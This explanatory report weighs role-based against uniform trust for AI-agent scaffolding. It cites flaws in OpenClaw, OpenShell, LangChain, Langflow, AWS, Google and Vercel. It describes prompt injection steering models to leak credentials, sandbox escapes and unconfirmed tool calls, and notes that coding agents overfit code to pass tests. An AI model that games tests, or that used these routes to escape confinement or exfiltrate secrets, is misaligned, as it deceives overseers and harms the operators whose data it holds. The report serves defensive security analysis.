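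Whether AI-written code carries a signature depends heavily on the tool. Of the 35 cases that the Radar dated to March, 27 involved Claude Code and four involved GitHub Copilot. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Zhao attributes most of Claude Code's lead to its always leaving a signature, whereas Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. The number of flaws linked to each tool therefore partly reflects how reliably it leaves a signature. Even Claude Code's commits can be missed if a search relies on the wrong signal. In a census of 180 million repositories, one common signal found only 3.3% of the tool's detected commits.

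Zhao also argues that AI must have caused more than 74 of the flaws. Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub, so a count that low would mean AI's code is far safer than human code, which he doesn't find credible. He is probably right that the count is much too low. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because an advisory published in 2026 may concern code written long before coding agents existed. AI's share of newly announced flaws would therefore lag behind its share of new commits even if every tool labeled all the code it wrote.

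### OpenClaw's missing traces

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, is the most difficult case for the Radar. It had over 300 security advisories when Zhao spoke to reporters, and he said the project relied heavily on vibe coding. The Radar could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of the advisories. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine this was because the authors had removed most of the traces.

From projects like this one, Zhao estimates that the true number of AI-linked flaws is five to ten times what the Radar detects, or roughly 400 to 700. The estimate relies rather heavily on OpenClaw. If models had introduced all 300 of its flaws, that project alone would raise the total from 74 to about 350. Knowing that a project uses a lot of AI also doesn't show which of its faulty lines a model wrote. The range is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured how many AI-linked flaws the Radar misses.

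OpenClaw's total has since doubled. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counted 629 advisories for it by 23 September 2026, more than for any other project in GitHub's reviewed collection. The study looked for coding agents in the commits that advisories cite. Those commits are usually the fixes, so the study can't show who introduced the flaws, but it does show that a search for labels can also produce false matches.

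Segal and colleagues linked 498 advisories to traces of coding agents, then discarded 29 because a tool's name had matched a person's, as can happen with "Claude". In 448 of the remaining 469, a commit credited an agent. In the other 21, the only evidence was an agent's instruction or configuration file in the project, which suggests that the developers use an agent but not that it wrote the fix. The researchers call all 469 "candidate" cases and don't claim to have verified authorship, since people can put whatever they like in a commit's author field.

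Georgia Tech next plans to recognise AI-written code without any label, from the way it names variables, structures functions and handles errors. Such a detector could recover some of OpenClaw's missing traces. It would have more trouble with mixed authorship, for example if Priya rewrites half of the model's code and the model may then revise hers a month later. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who commented on Corbet's message, handles this with a label that lists what the model did, such as design, code or tests. A detector couldn't reconstruct that list from the finished code alone.

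### Scaffolding that models already write

An author-based rule would be easiest to apply if AI-written code were a small, separate part of the scaffolding, but at some companies it isn't. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. That figure is company-wide and doesn't separate out the harness of Claude Code or any other product, but a company that sells coding agents probably doesn't build their scaffolding mostly by hand. LangChain goes further, with a system that revises its harness automatically.

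OpenClaw gives more direct evidence because it is itself scaffolding that connects a model to chat services and tools. Georgia Tech SSLab lists several OpenClaw flaws that it traces to commits with Claude Code's signature, and some are in the parts meant to enforce limits. One check on who could message the agent accepted display names, which users can change, instead of requiring fixed identifiers. Version 2026.2.22 fixed this. In another component, an empty list of approved users let everybody in when it should have let nobody in. A third flaw let OpenClaw write files outside its sandbox until version 2026.3.2.

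AI code gets merged into trusted positions and sometimes fails there. These cases can't show whether an engineer would have done better, because the Radar doesn't collect a comparable set of human mistakes.

An author-based rule becomes less selective as models write more of the code. Suppose the shop requires a senior engineer to sign off on every AI-assisted change. If models write a tenth of its code, the senior engineers can probably review those changes carefully. If models write nine tenths, the rule covers nearly everything, and the engineers must either spend most of their time on reviews or start approving changes they have hardly read. Claude Code's users, for example, approve nearly every command they are asked about. The remaining tenth of the code gets a lighter review just because a person typed it, even if it includes the module that opens the database connection.

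### What a label can do without enforcement

Defenders of disclosure know that people can lie about using a model. When Layton proposed deleting the kernel's label, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains several parts of the kernel, objected that he already found it useful for many patches. He said in his reply, which Stoakes (2026) quotes in *Documentation*, that he didn't care which model people named and would accept an invented name. He wanted a "signal" that someone had used a model so that he could review the patch accordingly. If contributors lied when he asked, he wrote, "that's on them". Brauner, in *coding-assistants*, likewise defended the shorter label as a prompt for careful review.

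Laurent Pinchart made a related argument in October, when the maintainers were about to remove the label. The Russian news site OpenNET, in *Линус Торвальдс раскритиковал предвзятое отношение к AI-инструментам* (2026), reports his view that a community should state its expectations even though some developers will cheat. Torvalds dismissed this as personal hang-ups about tools, but Pinchart has a point, because projects already depend on statements they can't check. With the DCO, for example, a maintainer usually can't know whether a contributor copied a function from a former employer.

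QEMU's developers acknowledged this when they drafted their ban. Berrangé, one of the drafters, wrote that reviewers ultimately "have to trust what contributors tell us about their patch origins", and that this had always been so. The rule was meant to make the project's expectations clear, so that a contributor who broke it would bear the responsibility. That works well for legal risk, because a court may consider whether QEMU took reasonable steps. But a contributor's promise doesn't stop an attacker who has found a hole in the query checker.

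Labels can also help when they are incomplete. Bonzini's proposal would have contributors mark their patches "AI-used-for:". He chose this slightly unusual wording partly because it shows whether they have read the policy. LPAR argues that a permanent record also has legal value, because the US Copyright Office expects applicants to identify the AI-generated parts of a work. It says that without such a record, nobody could enforce the kernel's open-source licence in the United States. LPAR acknowledges that case law hasn't settled the question, and its conclusion is probably too sweeping, but the argument gives projects a reason to keep labels that is unrelated to flaws in the code.

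These are good reasons for a project to ask. They apply best where most contributors are honest and a reviewer wants to know where to look harder. They apply less well to deciding which code may run alongside the database password, because the people who matter most there have a reason to hide something or are in too much of a hurry to mention it. If the shop reviews labelled code strictly and unlabelled code lightly, Priya's honesty delays her code by a week, while a dishonest contributor gets the lighter review by deleting the one-line label.

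The rule therefore fails in the dangerous direction, because code that loses its label gains trust. If the shop instead treated all code as AI-written unless somebody could prove otherwise, almost none would qualify for the exemption. A missing signature doesn't prove that a person wrote the code, and a person's name on a commit proves only that the person submitted it. The shop would end up applying its strict rule to nearly all of its scaffolding, including the parts that people wrote.

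## The case for one standard for all code

A company that can't tell which parts of its scaffolding a model wrote could stop asking. It would then decide what each piece of code may do without considering the author. The argument for such a single trust model goes roughly like this:

1. Scaffolding has serious flaws.
2. Much of it comes from strangers, through open-source libraries, or from models.
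3. People often can't find out who or what wrote a particular line.
4. A program's place in the system and its author are therefore poor grounds for giving it privileges.
5. Code should instead get only the privileges its job requires, and only when there is evidence that it will use them properly.

The claims about flaws, strangers and unknown authors are fairly well supported, and OpenClaw illustrates all of them. But they aren't enough on their own to establish the conclusion about privileges. Scaffolding can have serious flaws and still be much safer than a script that a model just wrote after reading a stranger's product review.

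Defenders of role-based trust already appeal to evidence, namely review and stability. They disagree with supporters of a single standard about whether a program's place in the system is a good enough substitute for looking at that evidence directly.

Nobody seems to have published a defence of the whole argument. NVIDIA wants to confine harnesses as well as generated code, NIST recommends evaluating all source code, whoever wrote it, and researchers have known since the 1990s how a computer can accept a program from an unknown author. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, comes close to such a defence by proposing to limit each agent to the access its task requires. But it assumes that the user's own agent is benign, and under a single trust model that assumption would need evidence.

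These sources also support different policies. A company could confine all its code, put all of it through the same review, or accept any code that comes with a proof of safety.

### Least privilege and zero trust

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) proposed eight design principles, which Levchenko was still teaching to students in *Principles* (2017). One of them, the principle of least privilege, holds that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to audit if somebody misuses a privilege.

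A related principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed. An agent's harness shouldn't keep its access for the rest of the day just because it passed a check when it started.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975) defines "confinement" as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it can't release the information. Borrowed programs were something of a special case then, but most of the code in an agent's scaffolding is now borrowed, in the sense that the company running the agent didn't write it.

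Zero trust applies similar thinking to company networks. Traditionally, anyone who got onto an office network could reach most of the machines on it. In its 2020 guidance on zero-trust architecture, NIST defines zero trust on the assumption that attackers may already be inside the network. A zero-trust system gives nobody implicit trust based on where they connect from or who owns the device. It decides each request separately and grants as little access as possible.

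That definition is about users, devices and networks, and it doesn't cover who wrote a program. But role-based trust also grants privileges based on location, in this case where a component sits in the agent, so the objection applies to it fairly naturally. NIST has not endorsed this extension of its idea.

### One boundary around the whole agent

OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source system for running agents, comes closest to confining everything. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes two main components that enforce the limits. The gateway, a central service, stores the policies and creates the sandboxes. Inside each sandbox, a program called the supervisor starts before the agent. It gives up privileges it doesn't need, restricts which files the agent can reach, and then launches the agent as a limited process.

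The agent's network requests go through a proxy that checks them against the policy. For some kinds of traffic, the proxy can let a program read from a service but not write to it. Like Vercel's injection proxy, the supervisor adds the real credentials only after a request passes the checks, according to NVIDIA's product page.

In NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, the harness starts inside the boundary, along with its plugins, its tools and any code the model directs. The orchestrator, a program that selects and coordinates harnesses, runs under its own policy. NVIDIA tells developers to treat every component above the boundary as untrusted, since it could be mistaken, compromised or adversarial.

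NVIDIA takes a stricter view of the harness than Vercel does because developers increasingly build harnesses so that users can replace core parts with plugins. If a harness is easy to modify, a company can't rely on it to enforce rules against modifying it. This is true whether a model or an engineer wrote the plugin.

NVIDIA also sorts deployments into four levels of control, based on how much authority the agent has, how much harm it could do and how likely it is to behave adversarially. Whether a person or a model wrote the code doesn't affect the level. The lowest level is for coding with disposable data, and the highest is for agents that run without the usual model safeguards or play the part of an attacker. An agent that changes production systems needs access limited to its task, independent checks, and human approval for high-impact actions.

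For the shop's support agent, this would mean running the harness, the query checker, the open-source library and the ten-line Python script inside the boundary. The module that logs in to the database would move outside, together with the password. A flaw in any of the confined parts would no longer expose the password, whoever wrote that part.

The change also affects how the shop identifies its customers. At present, the scaffolding identifies the customer from the login as customer 8812, and every later step relies on that. If the shop treats the scaffolding as untrusted, it can't rely on it for the customer's identity, because faulty scaffolding could request customer 8813's charges. Software outside the boundary has to check the login and restrict database access to that customer's records. NVIDIA makes the same point generally, saying that requests from above the boundary "carry no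 authority on their own".

OpenShell partly overcomes Nuno Campos's objection that no part of a fully sandboxed agent can have more privileges than the code the model writes. Its proxy can base access on the program making a request as well as the destination, so a tool that fetches web pages could have wider access than a script running beside it. This probably works less well when both are written in Python, since the same interpreter runs them.

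### The code that enforces the boundary

If a company distrusts everything inside a boundary, it has to trust whatever enforces the boundary, which can itself be flawed. On 25 August 2026, for example, NVIDIA disclosed a flaw that could let an attacker escape from an OpenShell sandbox. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026), an entry from Croatia's national computer-emergency team, gives the flaw's severity as 9.9 out of 10. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) lists versions up to 0.0.33 as affected, and NVIDIA's documentation gives the current version as 0.1.7.

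NVIDIA disclosed another flaw with the same score on the same day, in the part of OpenShell that sets up sandboxes. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65083* (2026) describes the flaw as an incomplete list of inputs to reject. Saltzer and Schroeder had advised against this design and wanted systems to refuse everything that nobody had explicitly permitted. People soon notice a mistake in a list of permissions, because the system refuses a legitimate request, but they may not notice for years when a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through.

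NIST's *CVE-2026-65091 Detail* describes a third flaw, which could let a malicious gateway run its own commands, so the gateway is also part of the trusted computing base. The next day, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) told users to apply any necessary updates.

Supporters of a single standard reply that some code must stay trusted, but as little as possible. Saltzer and Schroeder explained that normal use exposes most software faults but can leave a hole in the protection unnoticed indefinitely, because users don't normally try to do things they aren't allowed to do. Someone has to find the hole by reading the code line by line, which works only if there isn't much to read.

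OpenShell's trusted part is not especially small, since it includes the gateway, the supervisor, the proxy, the software that evaluates policies, and the operating system and container software underneath. At Anthropic, standard isolation software held while the company's own additions failed, which suggests that a company should be particularly wary of the newer pieces. NVIDIA acknowledges that enforcement "is not infallible" and that a policy can be wrong even when the software applies it correctly. To help catch faulty policies, OpenShell includes a tool that uses formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay within limits set by the operator. If they don't, the tool gives a specific action that would exceed those limits.

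The single trust model ties privileges to need and evidence, and it applies to the enforcing code too. A supervisor needs a lot of power, so a company should ask for more evidence about it than about anything it confines. By that standard, there was not yet enough evidence in August to trust a young product with two flaws rated 9.9 as a supervisor, though repairs and outside scrutiny can strengthen the case for it.

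### The same review for every author

NIST has come close to stating the second policy, equal review, as a rule. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya et al., 2024) supplements the agency's general framework for writing secure software. Its practices "do not distinguish between human-written and AI-generated source code" and rest on the assumption that "all source code should be evaluated for vulnerabilities and other issues before use".

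The sentence is weaker support than it looks. It comes from a paragraph on the document's scope and states an assumption, not a research finding. The document dates from July 2024, before models wrote most of the code at any major AI company. It covers the development of AI models and their integration into other software, but excludes deployment and operation. The shop could reasonably apply it to the query checker before release. It's much less clear that the document covers a Python script the model writes while a customer waits, even though "before use" suggests that it does.

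The practices are fairly ordinary. An organisation decides whether people, automated tools or both should examine its code, then records and ranks the problems they find. It tests the running program, perhaps with simulated attacks. A qualified person who wasn't involved in the design checks that it meets the security requirements. The guidance is voluntary, and organisations can adapt it to their risks, so they don't have to spend the same number of hours on every line.

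NIST does treat models differently in one respect. It suggests checking that a model isn't in a position to make significant security decisions without a human involved. A model-written function is source code like any other, but the model's choice of a `WHERE` clause is a decision made during operation, and a review of the scaffolding's source code won't cover it.

To hold all code to the same standard, the shop would write down the checks any component must pass before it can run alongside the password. These might include an automated scan, a set of hostile queries, and a reading by someone who didn't write the code. The query checker may already pass. The database connection module might not, because an engineer wrote it years ago and perhaps nobody has tested it against an attacker since. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025),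 a draft revision of NIST's general framework, counts "incorrect trust assumptions" as a kind of vulnerability. The belief that the module is safe because a person wrote it could be such an assumption.

The open-source library is too big for the shop's engineers to read, so they would have to rely on scans, the record of where the library came from, and tight limits. The Python script is harder to vet because nobody can read it in the few seconds before it runs. Automated checks are fast enough, but NVIDIA's red team repeatedly got past the ones in PandasAI. The shop would therefore give the script no privileges and confine it. Role-based trust leads to the same treatment, so for run-time code the two positions differ only in their reasons.

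Tools that apply the same test to everybody's code already exist. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes one that uses bounded model checking, which searches all of a program's possible behaviours, up to a fixed limit, for one that breaks a stated rule. Language models work out what each function is supposed to do, and a conventional solver then checks the code without needing to know who wrote it. The researchers ran the tool on both AI-generated systems and mature open-source software.

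Ordinary tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. *SWE-Proof* (2026) observes that coding agents can exploit the gaps by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the general problem. This matters for equal review because a model can run a project's tests many times and adjust its code until they pass. A person can also overfit a function to the tests, but has less patience for repeated attempts.

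### Accepting code on proof

A proof can cover every case at once. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes how a computer can use one to safely run a program from a source it has no reason to trust. The usual method was a digital signature, which shows that a trusted person or compiler produced the program. Necula considered this weak because it relies on "personal authority", and even trusted people make mistakes or occasionally act maliciously. His objection applies almost word for word to trusting code because of who wrote it.

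In his scheme, the recipient first publishes a safety policy. The policy defines which operations a program may perform and under what conditions, what will be true when it starts, and what must be true when it finishes. The producer then supplies the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient runs a simple checker on the proof. If the proof is valid, the recipient can run the program any number of times, at full speed, with no further safety checks.

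To connect the proof to the program, the recipient computes a logical formula from the program's instructions, working backwards from the end. For an instruction that copies a value from memory into a register (a small storage slot in the processor), the rule is roughly this:

```text
Before "load register B from address A", it must be true that:
  A is an address the program may safely read, and
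  whatever the next instruction requires is true
  once B holds the value stored at A.
```

Similar rules cover additions, branches and other instructions. Loops need an extra statement, called an invariant, that stays true on every pass. The rules and invariants together produce one formula for the whole program, and Necula proved that if the formula is true, the program will never read memory that the policy puts off-limits. The recipient computes the formula from the code it received, so the producer can't pass off a valid proof about a different program. If someone tampers with the code and the proof still checks, the altered program also obeys the policy.

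The recipient therefore has to trust the checker and its own policy, but not the author. An earlier paper, *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996), used the method to let a stranger's code run inside an operating system's kernel, the most privileged part of a computer's software, because the code came with a proof.

With proof-carrying code, the producer does the hard work of finding the proof. For complex programs this used to take experts months, which is the main reason few companies would have considered it for something like a query checker. Language models have considerably reduced the effort.

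Tu and Zhao (2025), in *Agentic Verification of Software Systems*, built an agent that constructs proofs about programs and submits them to Rocq, a long-established proof checker formerly called Coq. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, used Claude Code to prove that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. A compiler turns source code into code a machine can run, so an error in the compiler can break a program whose source is correct. Claude wrote about 7,800 lines of proof in roughly 96 hours. Human experts had needed several months for a closely related proof, and one researcher had tried to write this one by hand and set it aside.

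Paraskevopoulou gave Claude the related proof as a template and guided it in ordinary language, but wrote none of the new proof by hand. The main theorem covers only programs that eventually finish. The related proof also covered programs that run forever, but Claude found a counterexample showing that the technique used for those programs would not carry over. She describes the guarantees from such proofs as "unaffected by whether the code was written by a human or an LLM".

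By July 2026 a general coding agent could verify software without an expert's help. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that an agent proved all 217 targeted lemmas, or intermediate theorems, behind the safety of several components in the Rust programming language's standard libraries. These components handle memory that several parts of a program share, where mistakes are common and hard to find. The researchers also created a language for writing the agent's own harness, so that people could reuse and audit it, unlike improvised glue code.

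In both of these projects, people had already decided what the agent should prove. *SWE-Proof* tested the harder case, where someone must first turn an ordinary software problem into a precise statement. It started from known correct solutions and produced formal specifications, solutions and proofs for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects. In its evaluation of models, writing the specification was the main remaining obstacle.

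### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the properties someone specified. One of Necula's examples was a short function that adds up the numbers in a list. The policy required it to read memory safely and return an integer, so a function that always returned zero would also have satisfied it. The policy served Necula's purpose, which was to protect the system running the function, but it didn't ensure that the total was correct.

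The same problem could easily affect the shop. The message on the query checker's commit described its purpose as blocking queries that lack a customer filter. Suppose the shop asked a model to prove that the checker does this, and the model succeeded. The checker would still pass the following query, which contains a customer filter:

```sql
SELECT charged_on, amount
FROM charges
WHERE customer_id = 8812
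   OR charged_on >= '2026-10-01';
```

Because of the `OR`, the query returns every customer's charges since October. The proof would be valid, but the checker would not catch this mistake. A better specification would require every row a permitted query returns to belong to the logged-in customer. That is harder to prove, but it is what the shop wanted. Even then, the proof would depend on the shop identifying the customer correctly and on the database interpreting queries as the proof assumes.

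If a model writes both the specification and the proof, someone still has to confirm that the specification describes what the code should do. This is usually much less work than reading all the code, since the sentence about rows belonging to the customer is shorter than any program that enforces it. The shop's senior engineers could spend their afternoon on that sentence, and it would not matter whether Priya or her coding model had written the rest.

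Proofs for run-time code are further off. The shop could require each query to come with a proof that it returns only one customer's rows, and for simple queries the proof would be short, but the database's permissions can enforce the same limit without one. The Python scripts vary more than the queries, and the recent successes all involve software that people intend to keep. For ten lines that will run once, a sandbox takes less work than a proof.

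### Equal tests and different permissions

Some scaffolding can't work under the limits that suit a model's script. If the shop gave the database connection module no credentials, the agent couldn't look up charges. A single trust model that gave all code the same permissions would be unworkable or, worse, would push developers to give every component the permissions of the one that needs the most.

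The better interpretation is that the same rule applies to all code but results in different permissions because programs do different jobs. The connection module needs the database password and may have it if the module passes the tests. The Python script compares a few rows it has already received, so it gets no password, and it wouldn't get one even if Priya had written it herself. Least privilege has always worked this way. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted each program to have only the privileges its job requires.

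Least privilege and role-based trust treat most components the same way, giving passwords to connection modules and putting scripts in sandboxes. They differ over scaffolding that has access it doesn't need, or that has access without having been tested. The query checker needs only the text of a query and the customer's number, but under role-based trust it runs where it can read the password because it is part of the scaffolding. Under least privilege, the shop would run the checker in a separate process that can't read the password, so a flaw in it might let a bad query through but couldn't give the password away. A module that the team merged without reading would also lose its access until someone had tested it.

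If models did write more flawed code than people, a rule based on evidence should count a model's authorship of the query checker as some evidence against the checker. Supporters of a single standard can answer that labels are unreliable evidence of authorship, and that direct tests of the code usually make authorship less important anyway. An engineer should care who wrote the checker if she knows nothing else about it, but has little reason to once she has a proof of the right property. When the evidence falls between these two cases, a reviewer could reasonably use an honest label to decide which code to examine more closely, as Greg Kroah-Hartman does with kernel patches, without making the label a condition of access.

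The work of setting limits may be the more serious practical problem. Somebody has to work out what each component needs, write the permissions and keep them current as the agent changes. If the limits are too tight, people find them annoying and switch them off. Saltzer and Schroeder also had a principle about this, psychological acceptability, which Zhang, Su and colleagues apply to agents. In their design, a long-lived agent keeps the user's personal information and creates a temporary agent for each task, with only the data that the task requires. Nobody could write suitable rules by hand for every task, so software learns the data-sharing policy from how well earlier tasks went. A separate firewall applies fixed rules that the learning process can't alter.

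This makes least privilege less tedious to apply, but the software that sets the limits is now part of the trusted computing base. The shop would need evidence that the software had learned the right limits, and the fixed rules would have to catch the cases where it hadn't. A company with one support agent and a few tools can probably write its permissions by hand.

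## Security flaws found in agent frameworks

One argument for giving scaffolding the passwords is that it is reviewed and tested before release. Since late 2025, researchers have reported serious flaws in released scaffolding from LangChain, Langflow, AWS, Google and Vercel, and attackers have exploited four of Langflow's flaws. Some of the reported flaws are ordinary programming mistakes that could occur in any web service, while others arose because developers relied on model output.

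### LangChain's missing step

LangChain's core library had a flaw, CVE-2025-68664, in how it saved objects such as messages and tool calls as plain data and rebuilt them later. The library marks its own saved objects with a reserved key so that the loading code can recognise them. Ordinary data can contain the same key, and the saving functions did not alter such data to distinguish it. The loader therefore treated a user's data as one of LangChain's own objects, according to the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

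An attacker could use the flaw to obtain passwords and other secrets, which developers often keep in environment variables, the settings an operating system passes to a program. The loader could read secrets from these variables by default. Under some conditions, the flaw might also have let an attacker run code. Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher found the flaw, gives the official severity score as 9.3, or critical. NIST's separate ratings work out to 8.2, or high. LangChain fixed the saving functions in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 and stopped the loader from reading secrets from environment variables by default.

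The most common attack route was through the model's responses. An attacker can use prompt injection to shape data in parts of a response, and LangChain saved and reloaded those parts during routine work such as logging and streaming. Its advisory lists twelve vulnerable processes. If the shop had built its support agent on an affected version, sandboxing the ten-line Python script would not have stopped this attack, because the dangerous data would have passed through the scaffolding. Role-based trust confines the code a model writes, but scaffolding handles the rest of the model's output with full privileges.

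The mistake stayed for two and a half years in a package with about 847 million downloads. Cyata's researcher thinks reviewers missed it because a step was missing, which is harder to notice than a bad line of code.

LangGraph, LangChain's framework for longer-running agents, had a similar flaw in its caching code, which rebuilt objects from stored data without properly validating them. This could let an attacker run code with the privileges of the service. Researchers reported the flaw in December 2025, and Zero Day Initiative's *LangChain LangGraph BaseCache Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) announced it in March, when LangChain had an update available.

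### Langflow under attack

Langflow is an open-source tool for assembling agents from ready-made parts. Users can publish an arrangement of these parts, called a flow, for anyone to run without logging in. The function that builds a public flow should have used only the version saved in Langflow's database, but it also accepted a replacement from whoever made the request. It ran any Python code in that replacement without a sandbox, so a stranger could run code on the server.

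The CVE Program's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026), the official record for CVE-2026-33017, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 and lists version 1.9.0 as the fix. Langflow had repaired a similar flaw at a different endpoint in April 2025 by requiring a login. It could not do the same here because public flows were meant to be open to anyone.

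The security company Sysdig used honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks, and saw the first attempt to exploit the Langflow flaw within 20 hours of its disclosure on 17 March 2026. An attacker stole sensitive data just under 25 hours after disclosure, according to SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026). The attacker was after credentials and access keys, and an agent's scaffolding tends to hold many of them. Honeypots can show how fast attackers work but not how many real companies they stole data from.

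Besides Sysdig, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also reports that attackers have exploited the flaw, which it added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 March. The official CVE record appeared on 20 March, two days after the first attempted attack, so a company that waited for the record would have been late to respond.

In July, CISA added a second Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-55255, to its list of actively exploited vulnerabilities, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026). In August it added a third, CVE-2026-9198, which ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes as critical. CSA Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* scores it at 9.8 and lists versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 as vulnerable,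 so a company that had installed 1.9.0 to fix the March flaw was still exposed. On 1 September, Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) reported attacks on a fourth flaw, CVE-2026-0768.

At least three of the four flaws let someone with no account run code on the server. Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework for building agents, had a flaw of the same type, CVE-2026-4810. *CVE-2026-4810* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, classifies it as missing authentication for a critical function and rates it critical. Web developers have known for decades that dangerous functions need authentication. Google patched the flaw in version 1.28.1.

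### Two AWS flaws that involved the model

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers developers a function that installs Python packages in the sandbox where an agent runs its code. The function checked each package name against an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-12530* (17 June 2026) explains that a specially written name could make the installer fetch software from an attacker's server or expose files in the sandbox. AWS fixed the flaw in version 1.6.1.

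Five weeks later, AWS had to fix the same function again, in version 1.18.1, because package names could still carry commands into the sandbox. In *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), AWS advised customers who couldn't upgrade not to give the function "untrusted or model-generated input", or else to accept only names that follow the strict rules for Python packages. The second option follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to list what is permitted.

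The bulletins don't give CVSS scores, but AWS labels both "Important". The existing sandbox contained the effects of both flaws.

The other flaw was in Strands Agents, AWS's open-source kit for building agents. One of its tools makes web requests, and the company running the agent can attach a credential that the tool should send only to approved sites. The tool checked the destination, but it also let the model choose a network setting that could expose the credential in transit. A malicious web page could influence that choice through prompt injection. AWS fixed the flaw in version 0.8.2. AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) recommends that anyone who had configured credentials this way replace them, even if there is no sign of a leak.

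The Strands tool did much the same job as the injection proxy that Ubl and Arora recommend. Checking the destination protects a credential only if the model can't change anything else that determines where the credential goes.

### Tools that ran without a genuine request

Scaffolding is supposed to run a tool when the model requests it, sometimes after a person has confirmed the request. Between 20 July and 4 August 2026, three disclosures showed that scaffolding from Vercel, Google and AWS could run tools without a request from the model or confirmation from a person.

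A flaw in AWS's hosted harness let a logged-in caller run tools without going through the model or its associated security controls. The flaw exposed only tools that the customer had set up on that harness. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) reports that the company fixed the problem on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything.

Google's kit didn't adequately verify that a confirmation was genuine, as NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* explains. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) rates the flaw 9.3. The entry in OSV's database of open-source vulnerabilities, *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), links to Google's fix.

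Vercel's flaw was in a package that connects a harness to OpenCode, a coding agent that runs in a sandbox. Untrusted code in the sandbox could use tools that the harness keeps outside it, including tools that look up secrets. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026) rates the flaw medium severity and lists 1.0.28 as the first safe version.

That last case shows a weakness in the architecture that keeps secrets in the harness and runs generated programs elsewhere. The two parts have to communicate, and the package that connected them let generated programs do things that only the model should have been able to request. The separation was still useful, because without it an untrusted program could have read whatever the harness could read.

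### Would confinement have helped?

Some of these flaws are ordinary software errors, and others arose because developers trusted model output too much. Several are both, because an ordinary error becomes easier to trigger when a model supplies the input.

| Flaw | Kind of error | Effect of confining the scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain's saved objects | Ordinary error, usually reached through model output | Large, if the secrets were kept elsewhere |
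| Langflow's public flows | Ordinary error; no model needed | Large for stolen keys; smaller for misuse of connected services |
| Google's missing authentication | Ordinary error; no model needed | Large for the host machine |
| AWS's package installer | Ordinary error, with model output as a likely input | The sandbox already limited the harm |
| Strands web requests | Too much trust in model output | Large, if a separate proxy held the credential and restricted connections |
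| AWS and Google tool requests | Ordinary authorisation error | Small, unless the tools themselves had less power |
| Vercel's connection to its sandbox | Ordinary authorisation error | Small, because the flaw was in the link between the two sides |

Confinement works best against credential theft. Suppose the shop had used Langflow and an attacker had taken over the server in March. If the database password was in a configuration file, the attacker could use it from anywhere until the shop changed it. If a separate proxy held the password, the attacker could send queries through the proxy until the shop shut the server down, but wouldn't have the password afterward.

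During that time, the attacker's queries would still have all the permissions of the shop's database account. Confinement does little to stop the misuse of permissions that a component needs for its work, so it wouldn't have helped much with the AWS and Google tool requests either. In those cases, the useful limit is on what each tool can do. AWS observed that only configured tools were at risk, which is in effect an argument for least privilege, since a harness with three narrow tools exposed less than one with thirty.

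These cases weaken the claim that review makes scaffolding safe to trust as a whole. The reasons for confining generated programs still apply, since those programs would have been at least as dangerous in the same positions. It makes sense to reduce what scaffolding can access as well.

### How often the model is part of the problem

Individual cases can mislead, because researchers and journalists pick the interesting ones. For *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (2025), Shen, Dai and colleagues collected every known vulnerability in the 50 most popular open-source agent applications they could find on GitHub, searching the CVE database, the projects' own advisories and public bug reports. They found 221 vulnerabilities, with an average severity of 7.89, and 74.1% were high or critical.

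The largest group, 95 flaws, was in user interfaces, where the causes closely resembled those in applications without a model. Another 68 were in the tools that agents use. The most common single cause in the study, behind 52 of these 68, was that developers passed the model's output to a tool without properly checking it. Shen and colleagues classify 82 flaws, or 37.1%, as specific to agents, meaning that an attack has to involve the model, its prompts or the documents it consults.

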